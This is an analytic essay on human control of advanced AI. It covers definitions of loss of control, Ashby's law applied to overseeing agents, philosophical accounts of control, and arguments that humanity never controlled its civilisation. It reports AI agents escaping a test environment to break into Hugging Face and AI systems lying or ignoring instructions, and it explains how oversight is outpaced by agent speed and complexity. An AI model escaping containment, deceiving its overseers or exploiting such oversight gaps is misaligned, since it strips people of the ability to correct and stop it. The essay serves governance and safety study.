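# Human control of advanced AI, and what control means when humans and AI systems act as one

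## Two meanings of staying in control

The debate about human control of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns whether people will be able to direct and stop AI systems more capable than themselves, and whether people will still shape their own societies once such systems do much of the work. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each voiced this worry in the field's first decades, and governments now address it in law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by over 100 experts, describes researchers who think that AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. Other researchers expect that AI will never have the abilities this would take, or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. The report traces the dispute to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will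 tend to behave and where people will use it. People on every side also mean different things by "control", a simpler obstacle that gets less attention.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal with little or no human supervision, using tools such as a web browser and sometimes passing tasks to other agents. For example, an agent can book a flight that a chatbot would only suggest. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Alignment is an AI system's tendency to use its abilities in keeping with human intentions or values. It always matters whose intentions or values are meant, since a system that serves its developer faithfully may work against its users. In practice most researchers study only whether a system behaves as intended, because scientists still largely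 don't know what goals, if any, today's systems have, as Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Oversight is watching what an AI system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. A developer can oversee a badly aligned system closely enough to keep it from doing harm, and can leave a well-aligned one with almost no oversight.

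### Control of a system and control of the future

Control of an AI system is people's ability to direct, correct and stop it. An engineer who can change an agent's instructions, undo its mistakes and shut it down has this kind of control. Control of the future is people's collective ability to decide what kind of society they will live in, whatever tools they use. It belongs to a population and its institutions, and even a society without AI, such as ancient Rome, can have more or less of it.

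Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, between losing control of AI systems and losing the ability to influence the world in desired ways. They object that other writers often imply that the first loss means the second without showing how one would lead to the other. The criticism is fair, because each kind of control can exist without the other.

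In July 2026, people lost control of an AI system while keeping control of the future. During an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, AI agents got out of their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a major platform for sharing AI models (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it*, 2026). The incident was serious enough that a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly made it the subject of its first brief, according to the UN Economic Commission for Africa's *Key risk factors for AI loss of control came together* (2026). OpenAI had lost control of the agents, but voters, courts and parliaments had as much say over the direction of society after the break-in as before it.

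The reverse case would be a government whose AI agents obey it perfectly, and which uses them to watch every citizen and break up every opposition party before it can meet. Officials can redirect or switch off any agent at will, so their control of the systems is complete. The citizens have lost any say in what their society becomes because the agents are so obedient. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and that a state that controls a highly capable AI threatens its rivals just as a state that loses control of one does.

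If nobody could stop an AI system powerful enough to override governments, people would lose both kinds of control, over the system and over the future. Most people have this scenario in mind when they hear "loss of control", and it has shaped the official definitions.

### How official documents define the loss

For Bengio and colleagues, people have lost control when one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems able to do many kinds of task) operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They call this active loss of control. It would happen only if AI systems had the ability to undermine human control, tended to use that ability, and were in a setting that gave them the opportunity. Bengio and colleagues also recognise passive loss of control, where people adopt AI so widely, and rely on it so heavily for decisions, that human control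 gradually erodes. They cover the passive kind in a footnote, a glossary entry and part of a separate section on human autonomy.

A society that leaves its decisions to AI doesn't fit the main definition well. Some company or ministry might still control each system, in which case no system would be operating outside of anyone's control. A surveillance state whose AI systems obey it doesn't count as a loss of control either.

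Unusually, Bengio and colleagues define control itself. Their glossary defines it as "the ability to influence the behaviour of a system in a desired way", which includes adjusting or halting the system. This definition covers only control of a system. The closest entry to control of the future is "collective autonomy", which appears a few lines earlier and means a group's real capacity to form shared values and goals and to act on them, without undue outside influence and with meaningful options. The glossary does not connect the two entries.

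Casper and colleagues, whose research agenda of July 2026 drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, define loss of control more broadly. They too describe advanced AI operating outside human control with no clear way back, but they explicitly include cases where people cede control passively. They also discuss people who deliberately release highly autonomous agents, some of which already earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, and slow changes through which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. Using one label for both kinds of control covers more cases, but readers have to work out each time whether "loss of control" means that an AI system has escaped or that a society has gradually given up control.

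Lawmakers have mostly treated control as control of the machine. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary 2025 code that helps AI companies comply with the EU's AI Act, describes the risk of losing control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter's glossary doesn't define control, but this description implies that controlling a model means being able to direct it, modify it and shut it down.

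*California SB 53* (2025) offers less help. It requires developers of the largest AI models to report any "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" within 15 days of discovering it. The law defines "property" but not control or loss of control, so a developer whose model injures someone through an ordinary software fault must decide for itself whether the fault was a loss of control.

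Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models, compared a range of definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. The definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, and on whether what is lost is control or oversight. Some also require that recovery be close to impossible, while the European code leaves this open.

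The widest definition they quote comes from a 2025 bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It covers, among other things, an AI system that behaves "contrary to its instruction or programming". Read literally, that includes a chatbot that writes a page when its user asked for a paragraph. The Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a loss of control under the senators' bill. Under California's reporting rule, it would count only if somebody had died or been injured, and under Bengio and colleagues' definition, only if control had been nearly impossible to regain.

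Stix and colleagues respond by sorting events into degrees, based on how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. A "strict" loss is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The scale is sensible for emergency planners, but it has no obvious place for a future in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their study because they consider it too uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also grades the loss by levels, but predicts that it will emerge gradually, as AI models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions.

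Most of these documents therefore define loss of control without defining control. Chin and colleagues make this their main criticism of the field, and propose defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Whether or not one accepts their proposal, a definition of loss of control needs to cover both kinds of control. The simplest definition is a lasting reduction in either kind, provided that anyone who uses the phrase says which kind they mean.

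### Why the question is pressing

By the end of 2026, AI agents do a growing share of skilled work, including monitoring other AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that the time agents can work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July, Casper and colleagues wrote that AI developers use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, and warned that human operators may struggle to understand or verify the results. The same month, the Loss of Control Observatory, which tracks reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control, recorded more than 300 incidents, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). That count also rises when more people use agents or report incidents, so it can't show by itself that the systems are behaving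 worse. Casper and colleagues still judged in July that existing systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of control, but people may get little warning if that changes. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer's escapes, while the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind what the agents can do.

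### Four outcomes

People who worry about control, or who think the worry misplaced, usually have one of four outcomes in mind:

- Takeover: AI systems seize power over society against people's will.
- Gradual disempowerment: people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI replaces human participation and without any AI seizing power.
- Handover: people deliberately transfer authority over society's direction to AI.
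- Merger: people and AI systems become so interdependent that they act as one.

A takeover would end both kinds of control at once, whereas gradual disempowerment could end people's control of the future while every off switch still worked. Gradual disempowerment also differs from a handover, in which people, or at least their representatives, choose the outcome. People would instead agree to many small conveniences without ever agreeing to their combined effect.

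AI companies began openly disagreeing about handover in November 2026, when Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as Mills (2026) reports in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. The word can refer to transferring tasks or transferring authority. A society that lets AI drive cars because it drives more safely than people transfers a task, but may keep all its authority over where the roads go. If people handed over authority as well, how much control of the future they lost would depend largely on whether they could take that authority back.

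Some people also advocate merging humans with AI. Mills notes that Elon Musk, who expects superintelligence to reduce humans to something like pet Labradors, has backed technology to amplify the human brain with machine computation so that people keep an advantage. Humans and AI can also partly merge without surgery, as in an organisation whose staff and AI agents can no longer do their work without each other.

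The official definitions are hard to apply to such an organisation. In a ministry, for example, AI agents might draft policy based on what officials approved in the past, while the officials have learned what is feasible from years of reading the agents' drafts. Each time the officials choose a draft, their choice shapes the next ones. Somebody could still switch the agents off, but the ministry would then stop working too, and nobody could say which of its aims had been the officials' own.

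In takeover, gradual disempowerment and handover, power passes between people and AI, which are assumed to be separate. The European code's references to humans who direct, modify or shut down a model rest on the same assumption. In the ministry, there is no clear line between what directs and what is directed. If people and AI act as one system, "humans control the AI" no longer describes a relation between two separate things, and it is unclear what the people inside that system would need in order to be in control.

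## What it takes to be in control

Whether the officials in such a ministry are in control depends on what control requires. Chin and colleagues begin with a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he can't cook. He has plenty of influence over the land but doesn't get what he wants from it. They conclude that control is mainly about getting what one wants, and that influence over other things is only a means to that.

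Their full definition of control is being able to "set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion" and then achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states, any of which would do. For example, many different temperatures satisfy the goal of keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C.

Nobody can control whether they travel faster than light, because it is unattainable. A lottery winner reached an attainable goal, but by luck, and so not reliably. People who want the sun to rise tomorrow don't control whether it does, because it will rise whatever they do. What counts as attainable also changes over time. A moon landing was unattainable for most of history but realistic by the middle of the twentieth century. Chin and colleagues leave the thresholds for "plausibly" and "reliably" to whoever sets the goal, who might want a computer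 system to run 95% of the time or just want to arrive somewhere barring extraordinary events.

In this account, the entity is whoever sets a goal, and the system is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. An entity can be a person, a company or a loose community such as the world's mathematicians. A sufficiently goal-directed AI could also be one, whether or not it is conscious. The entity and the system can overlap to any degree. When the United States decided to put a man on the moon, its government set the goal and was also part of the system that achieved it, along with up to 400,000 workers. A definition that required the controller to be separate from what it controls would be hard to apply to this case, or to a ministry that can't work without its AI agents.

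### Four conditions

An entity in control must be able to set goals and to change them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who runs into heavy traffic on the way to the airport and refuses to consider another road. The tourist clings to a small goal, the route, and so misses the flight and loses the holiday. A deadlocked parliament, by contrast, can't settle on a goal at all.

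The system also needs a working control loop. It has to sense what is going on, decide what to do, intervene, and then sense what changed. A bus company that measures demand only through its timetable app will miss many elderly passengers, who are less likely to use the app, and may cut the routes they depend on. Even if the company's decision follows from its data, the loop has failed at the sensing stage.

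Requisite variety means having enough different responses to match the disturbances that arise. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard, either because it is too weak or because someone has capped its power to save fuel. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (effective variety). Whether the heater keeps the room warm depends on its effective variety.

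Finally, if parts of the system have goals of their own, those goals must fit the goals of the whole. Suppose a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for delivering every parcel within the day, and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address. A driver can scan the barcode, keep the parcel and collect the bonus. The driver, not the company, is then in control. The goals have to fit only where one affects the other, so it doesn't matter to the company if the driver also wants to learn the guitar.

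Control always belongs to someone in particular and applies at a particular level. Even an honest driver decides how to handle the truck, while the company decides which parcels should arrive where. Losing control at one level doesn't always mean losing it at the next. If one truck crashes, the company can send another, but it can't replace most of its fleet after an earthquake.

A weakness of this definition is that people can gain control by wanting less. In the formal version, an entity is in control if every goal it sets is plausible and comes with a system likely to achieve it. A prisoner who has learned to want only a tidy cell passes that test. Chin and colleagues add that an entity in control can set its goals freely, which a prisoner can't. But their test measures only whether people reach the goals they set, and it should also measure how many other goals they could have reached.

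### Ashby's law

The condition of requisite variety rests on a theorem by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) explains the theorem through a game between D, which stands for disturbances, and R, the regulator that has to deal with them. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

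| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome *a*, R can get it every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force *b* or *c* just as easily.

Not every table is this favorable to R. To find out what R can achieve in general, Ashby excludes tables in which a column contains the same outcome twice, because a single response would then handle two disturbances and make R's task easier. In the remaining tables, R must change its response whenever the disturbance changes if it is to keep the outcome the same.

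Suppose there are *n* possible disturbances and *m* possible responses, and R has chosen a response for each disturbance. At least one response must then be used for at least *n*/*m* disturbances. These disturbances all lead to different outcomes, because no outcome repeats within a column. So at least *n*/*m* different outcomes remain possible, whichever responses R chooses.

Someone uses a cooler to keep a water bath at a constant temperature. Any one of twelve disturbances might warm the bath, by 1 degree, 2 degrees and so on up to 12. The cooler has three settings, which remove 1, 5 or 9 degrees. Under any one setting, different disturbances lead to different temperatures. The best plan is to remove 1 degree after the four mildest disturbances, 5 after the next four and 9 after the four strongest. The water then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees too warm. These four outcomes equal the twelve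 disturbances divided by the three settings, and no plan can leave fewer. Six well-chosen settings would leave two outcomes, and the cooler would need 12 settings to hold the bath at exactly one temperature.

A more general form of the law takes account of how likely each disturbance is. It uses entropy, written H, which measures average uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice between four equally likely options has 2. If E stands for the outcome, then

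H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

The law holds because no outcome repeats within a column, so anyone who knows both the response and the outcome can work out which disturbance occurred. The response and the outcome together must therefore have at least as much entropy as the disturbance. This means H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), which rearranges to H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). If all 12 disturbances of the bath are equally likely, H(D) is about 3.58 bits. With three settings, H(R) is at most about 1.58 bits, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty about the temperature remain, as much as in a choice between four equally likely outcomes.

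### What the law implies for oversight

People who oversee AI agents are in R's position. An official who can only approve or reject an agent's proposals supplies at most 1 bit per proposal, however many ways it could go wrong. The overseer also has to respond as fast as disturbances arrive. If agents make 1,000 decisions an hour and a reviewer can properly read 50, the other 950 get no response. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a security guard sees a particular entrance once every three minutes, so an intruder has about two and a half minutes to force it unnoticed.

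They also describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex to follow, who can't decide what to do and so does nothing. The process still formally has a human overseer. Telling that person to concentrate harder won't help, because the gap between the task and the overseer's abilities is part of the design. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. An office that can easily answer one freedom of information request may miss its legal deadlines if a thousand arrive at once, even if the AI that wrote them isn't trying to gain control of the office.

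People may still be able to stop a fast and complex system. A stop button halts the system whichever of many faults has occurred, so it falls outside the tables that Ashby considers. Someone who only wants to prevent harm may need no other response if they notice the fault in time and halting is safe. Someone who also wants the work done has to correct the system, and different faults need different corrections, so AI agents can be hard to direct even when they are easy to stop.

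The entropy form can also make an overseer look safer than they are. Entropy is an average, so a very rare disturbance adds almost nothing to it. An overseer might be able to counter nearly all the variety in a system's behaviour but not the one-in-a-million event that would do the most damage.

### Simplifying and delegating

A controller with too little variety can simplify the environment or delegate. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who watches each attack and parries it, with a tortoise, whose shell protects it from all sorts of bites and blows, so it doesn't have to tell them apart. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the cybernetics website Principia Cybernetica, uses this kind of buffering to dispute the slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". Its example is a bacterium that has only two actions, moving at random more often or less often, yet finds food and avoids poisons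 in complicated surroundings.

The shell and the bacterium limit the theorem's scope but don't refute it, since it covers only disturbances that need different responses. If up to *k* disturbances can lead to the same outcome under a single response, the minimum entropy of the outcome falls by log₂ *k* bits. So anyone who argues from Ashby's law that people can't control advanced AI has to show that the AI's behaviour will keep requiring different responses.

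Designers can often keep a system out of situations it can't handle safely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists. AI developers similarly limit which websites an agent can visit. These barriers make the agent less useful, and somebody has to maintain them. They can also fail, as one did before the Hugging Face break-in.

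Delegation leaves the environment unchanged and adds people or machines to deal with it. The delivery company's drivers can respond to every closed road and flat tyre, which the company itself could never do. The company then needs only enough variety to manage the drivers, which involves far fewer surprises than dealing with the roads. Chin and colleagues connect this to the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which an organisation keeps control of its higher goals by giving up some control lower down. For instance, knowledge workers may solve a problem only if their managers let them work on it in their own way.

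Delegation works only if the delegate's goals fit those of the person delegating. A driver who is free to find a way around a closed road is also free to steal the parcels, and rules to prevent theft tend to limit the driver's ability to reroute. Good delegates also shield the people they serve from trouble. Ashby remarks that nobody in a room with a very good air conditioner and drawn blinds can tell what the weather is like, and that a skilled provider can get a family through hard times without the family noticing. A manager with excellent staff, human or AI, may be just as unaware of problems. People who use AI to oversee AI, as developers increasingly do, need some way to check the overseer's goals. They can't rely only on the fact that nothing has gone wrong so far.

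### Three other accounts of control

Philosophers have often approached control through moral responsibility. In 1998, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people need guidance control over their actions to be morally responsible for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain that guidance control has two conditions: the process that leads to the action must be at least moderately responsive to reasons, and it must be the person's own. An agoraphobic who knows that someone in the street needs help, but whose phobia keeps him indoors, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons well enough but fails the second. People who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin are responsible for the result, since they chose to rely on the coin.

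Regulative control is more demanding, because the person must also have been able to do otherwise. Fischer and Ravizza illustrate the difference with a learner driving a car with dual controls. The learner turns right for her own reasons. If she had tried to turn left, the instructor would have overridden her and steered right. She has guidance control of the turn but not regulative control, and they hold that guidance control is enough to make her responsible.

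Under Chin and colleagues' definition, the learner isn't in control of where the car goes. The car was going to turn right whatever she did, so her goal was certain to be met, and she couldn't have made the car turn left instead. Their definition is therefore closer to regulative control than to guidance control. A person can be responsible for an outcome even if it would have happened whatever they did.

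Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend guidance control to machines. They wanted to give content to "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons that many governments and campaigners had endorsed before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. They treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and propose two necessary conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
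- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Its answers were right, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it wasn't tracking what its users cared about. A human "in the loop" who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on doesn't meet the tracing condition, because they lack the understanding it requires. A designer who does understand the system can meet that condition from far away.

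Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A commander who carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon they know can't comply with the laws of war meets both conditions for such control, and is culpable for that reason. The reasons the system tracks can also be those of designers, programmers or lawmakers rather than users, so a system can be under meaningful human control even when the person using it has hardly any control.

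Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, treats control as a matter of degree. Control can be more or less direct. A driver who turns the steering wheel has more direct control than someone who asks a chauffeur to turn. Control can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather and when tired, while a poor driver does so only in good conditions. Nyholm lists five further dimensions of control, which are how far a thing follows one's values or instructions, how well one understands it, whether one can monitor it, how easily and precisely one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Different people can have different aspects of control, so that many people have a little and nobody has much. Nyholm also argues that controlling others can be wrong, which is a separate question from who has control.

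### A thermostat, a taxi and a minister

The four accounts agree on easy cases, such as a sober driver on an empty road, but disagree on cases where someone sets a machine, gives an instruction or approves other people's work.

| | Chin and colleagues | Fischer and Ravizza | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Nyholm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Not in control, as it sets no goals | Not in control, as it can't weigh reasons | Under the control of people who set and understand it | A means of indirect control |
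| Taxi passenger | In control of the destination but not the route | Controls the request but not the driving | The ride is under human control, though not necessarily the passenger's | Has indirect control, as robust as the driver is reliable |
| Minister who signs every draft | In control only if the drafts serve goals she set | In control of signing, and responsible for it | Perhaps nobody is in control | Has some dimensions of control, while officials have others |

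A thermostat senses, decides and intervenes, and with a strong enough boiler it has all the variety it needs for "complete control of the outcome" in Ashby's game. It has no control on Chin and colleagues' account, because someone else chose the temperature. It also fails Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, because it would go on heating an empty house and can't take responsibility for doing so.

Suppose a landlord sets the thermostat to 14°C and locks the cover. By the first account, the tenants have lost control of the temperature in their home. By Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, the heating may still be under meaningful human control, because it does what the landlord wants and the landlord understands it. One could reply that the tenants' comfort is among the relevant reasons, and that the thermostat fails to track it. This definition of control doesn't specify whose reasons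 are relevant, so a dispute about control can become one about whose interests count.

A taxi passenger gives an address and leaves the rest to the driver. On Chin and colleagues' account, she is in control because she has set an attainable goal, found a reliable system for achieving it, and can change the goal on the way. The driver's wish to get paid keeps his goals close enough to hers. But if he runs a red light and hits someone, then on Fischer and Ravizza's account the driver was in control, because his decision-making steered the car.

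In a driverless taxi, more direct control could leave the passenger with less control of the outcome. Nyholm uses the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's example of a self-driving car that obeys every spoken order, so it stops in the middle of a motorway when someone tells it to stop. A car that waited for a safe place to pull over would give its passenger less direct control, but she would be better able to reach her destination alive. She would therefore be more in control by Chin and colleagues' definition.

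The accounts disagree most about the minister. Suppose her officials send her 200 drafts a week, and she reads the summaries and has never sent a draft back. She has intrinsic variety because she could refuse any of them. But her effective variety is a single response, approval, with an entropy of zero, so by Ashby's law all the variety in the drafts passes into policy.

But her record is also what we would expect if she were completely in control, since officials who knew exactly what she wanted would never send her anything she had to refuse. The tracking condition distinguishes the two situations by whether the drafts would change if her aims changed. A new minister with different aims provides a natural test, because if the drafts stay the same, the department was in control all along.

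Under Fischer and Ravizza's account, which is harder on her, she is responsible for what she signs even if the department decides what that is. She would presumably refuse a draft that closed every hospital in the country, so her signing responds to strong reasons, and she knowingly adopted the habit of trusting her officials.

The tracing condition may fail altogether. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use, so there is a responsibility gap. The same gap arises in the ministry if the officials understand the drafts but regard them as the minister's decisions, while the minister accepts that the decisions are hers but doesn't understand the drafts.

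There is no rule for combining Nyholm's dimensions into an overall judgment of whether the minister is in control. They are more useful for describing how her position changes. She might stop monitoring results one year and lose her grasp of the details the next, while keeping her power to refuse a draft throughout, so her control can diminish without there being a particular day on which she loses it.

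For questions about a whole society, Chin and colleagues' definition is the most useful of the four. It covers choosing goals as well as achieving them, it always specifies who is in control and of what, and it still applies when the people who set the goals are part of the system that pursues them. But it doesn't cover where the goals came from. If the minister has learned what to want from years of reading drafts, she still sets goals and achieves them, and the drafts would still change if her wishes did. Of the conditions in the four accounts, only Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own gives a reason to doubt that she is in control.

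## Whether humans have ever controlled their civilisation

If it is hard to say whether a minister controls her own department, it is harder to say whether anyone controls a civilisation. Some people think nobody ever has, so the fear of losing control to AI is confused. Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, answers no to the question in his title, because "we never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have". Edward Lee is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. The argument has four steps:

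1. Only an agent that can set goals and achieve them can be in control.
2. Humanity as a whole is not such an agent.
3. The large outcomes of history come from competition, selection and unplanned coordination.
4. So humans have never controlled their civilisation, and can't lose control of it.

Step 1 follows from the definition that Chin and colleagues propose, so anyone who accepts the definition has to respond to the rest of the argument. Lee calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". This seems right, since humanity as a whole has never met or signed an agreement. He also asks whether "we" might mean Silicon Valley's engineers, Wall Street's investors or politicians, but doubts that any such group decides where technology goes. Most of the evidence for the argument concerns how large-scale outcomes come about.

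### Order without a plan

Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), argued that people trying only to remove an inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage arrive at results they never foresaw. He wrote that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". English speakers, for example, created their language without anyone designing it.

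According to Liberty Fund, which publishes the book online, this remark led the economist Friedrich Hayek to his idea of "spontaneous order". Hayek's best-known example is the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers around the world use less of it without agreeing on anything or knowing the cause. Hayek thought this worked better than a plan, because no planner could collect everything the manufacturers know. So an outcome that nobody controls can be a good one. The Scottish philosopher also claimed less than later sceptics do. In a longer passage reprinted by FEE, an American free-market foundation, he writes that people "seldom", rather than never, change course to follow one person's plan.

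Lee applies the idea to technology. For most of his 40 years as an engineer, he believed his designs were purely his own creations. He now thinks the programming languages, software libraries and search engines he used shaped his programs more than his decisions did. Engineers introduce variations, some of which survive. He borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy other boats, and a very bad boat sinks before anyone can copy it, so one could say that the sea designs the boats. In a later lecture, *Are We In Control?* (2022), Lee compares users to the sea because they determine which technologies survive, but adds that technology also changes its users.

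Two older books extend the doubt to how people choose their goals. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (1954) that once people can measure which method is most efficient, nobody really chooses between methods. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have, which he called reverse adaptation. After a city builds motorways, for instance, its residents start to want the suburbs and shopping centres that motorways make possible. If most goals arise this way, people could get everything they want and still not be in control.

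### Whether technology could have gone differently

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, defend a bolder version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, rather than to a ship's captain. People can hold the stream back for a while but can't keep it from reaching the bottom.

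Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed patent papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876. Societies without contact also come to resemble each other. When the Spaniards reached Mexico in 1519, they found street grids, irrigated fields, tax officials and a hereditary nobility, though the two societies had developed separately for more than 10,000 years.

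Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport. He also objects that no evidence could count against the theory. If people can make a technology but don't, the theory's defenders can always say the technology wasn't important enough. This objection is only partly fair, because Barnett and colleagues do state a condition. They think people can't refuse a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. In their view, Americans could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job, and countries could ban human cloning because any advantage would take decades to appear. Anyone can test that condition by naming the decisive technologies in advance.

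Barnett and colleagues suggest nuclear weapons as the true test, since nothing else can replace them and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The result is mixed. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, but in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The world's stockpile has fallen by more than 80% since 1986, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. So even if somebody was bound to invent the bomb, people still had some say in how many states would own it and how they would use it. Barnett and colleagues accept that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. They end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which only makes sense if people can at least choose the timing.

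### Control as a fantasy

Some social theorists reject the idea of control on principle. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whom Chin and colleagues discuss, build on the work of the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann. They think social systems continually reproduce themselves according to their own logic, so outsiders can disturb them but never instruct them. They see politics as more like a turbulent ecology than a machine, and control as a "fantasy" that is now collapsing. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson made a similar argument in London in 1967. Pickering's *Cybernetics in the Anthropocene* recounts that Bateson saw the world as a tangle of feedback loops that hold each other in check. In his view, people can act on such a world but can't control it in a simple, linear way.

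Watson and Brezovec recommend replacing control with "attunement", which means observing how a system works and shaping its conditions without trying to command it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they call control. A gardener can't order a tomato plant to grow, but if she waters and feeds it she will have tomatoes most summers. It makes little difference whether one calls this control or attunement, but one does need some word to distinguish her from a neighbour who plants nothing.

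Lee faces the same difficulty, because anyone who can reliably redirect something is steering it. He thinks that laws can nudge the evolution of technology through incentives and penalties, much as gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker.

### Outcomes that nobody wants

Competition is a harder problem for people who believe in human control, because it can defeat even those who know exactly what they want. *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes multipolar traps, in which each competitor can gain an edge by sacrificing something they all value. Those who refuse fall behind, and eventually everyone has made the sacrifice and nobody has an edge. Its most extreme example is a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must help to kill anyone who breaks the rules or refuses to enforce them. Every citizen hates this system, but nobody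 can safely be the first to stop.

In a more realistic trap, two rival countries, A and B, each decide whether to build a new weapon. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. So both build and get 2, although both would prefer to hold back and get 3. Each government fully controls its own arsenal, but neither can bring about the outcome that both prefer.

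Changing the payoffs can remove the trap. Suppose a treaty takes 2 points from any country that builds the weapon, perhaps through lost trade. Building is then worth 2 when the other side holds back and 0 when it builds, so holding back is better in both cases. The rivals may also hold back without a treaty if they expect to face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each country holds back until the other builds, and from then on always builds. A country that builds first gains 1 point immediately but loses 1 point in every later round. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another.

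This kind of truce works only if each side can see what the other is doing, and a treaty needs somebody to enforce it. Alexander points out that governments and other institutions can get people out of traps by changing their incentives, but that the people who run these institutions also compete with one another.

### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1959, after a Soviet proposal, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating it. The WHO stepped up its campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected at least 10 million people a year. Vaccinating whole populations proved difficult in many places, so health workers began searching for outbreaks and vaccinating the people around each case. The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared the disease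 eradicated in May 1980. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on it during the Cold War.

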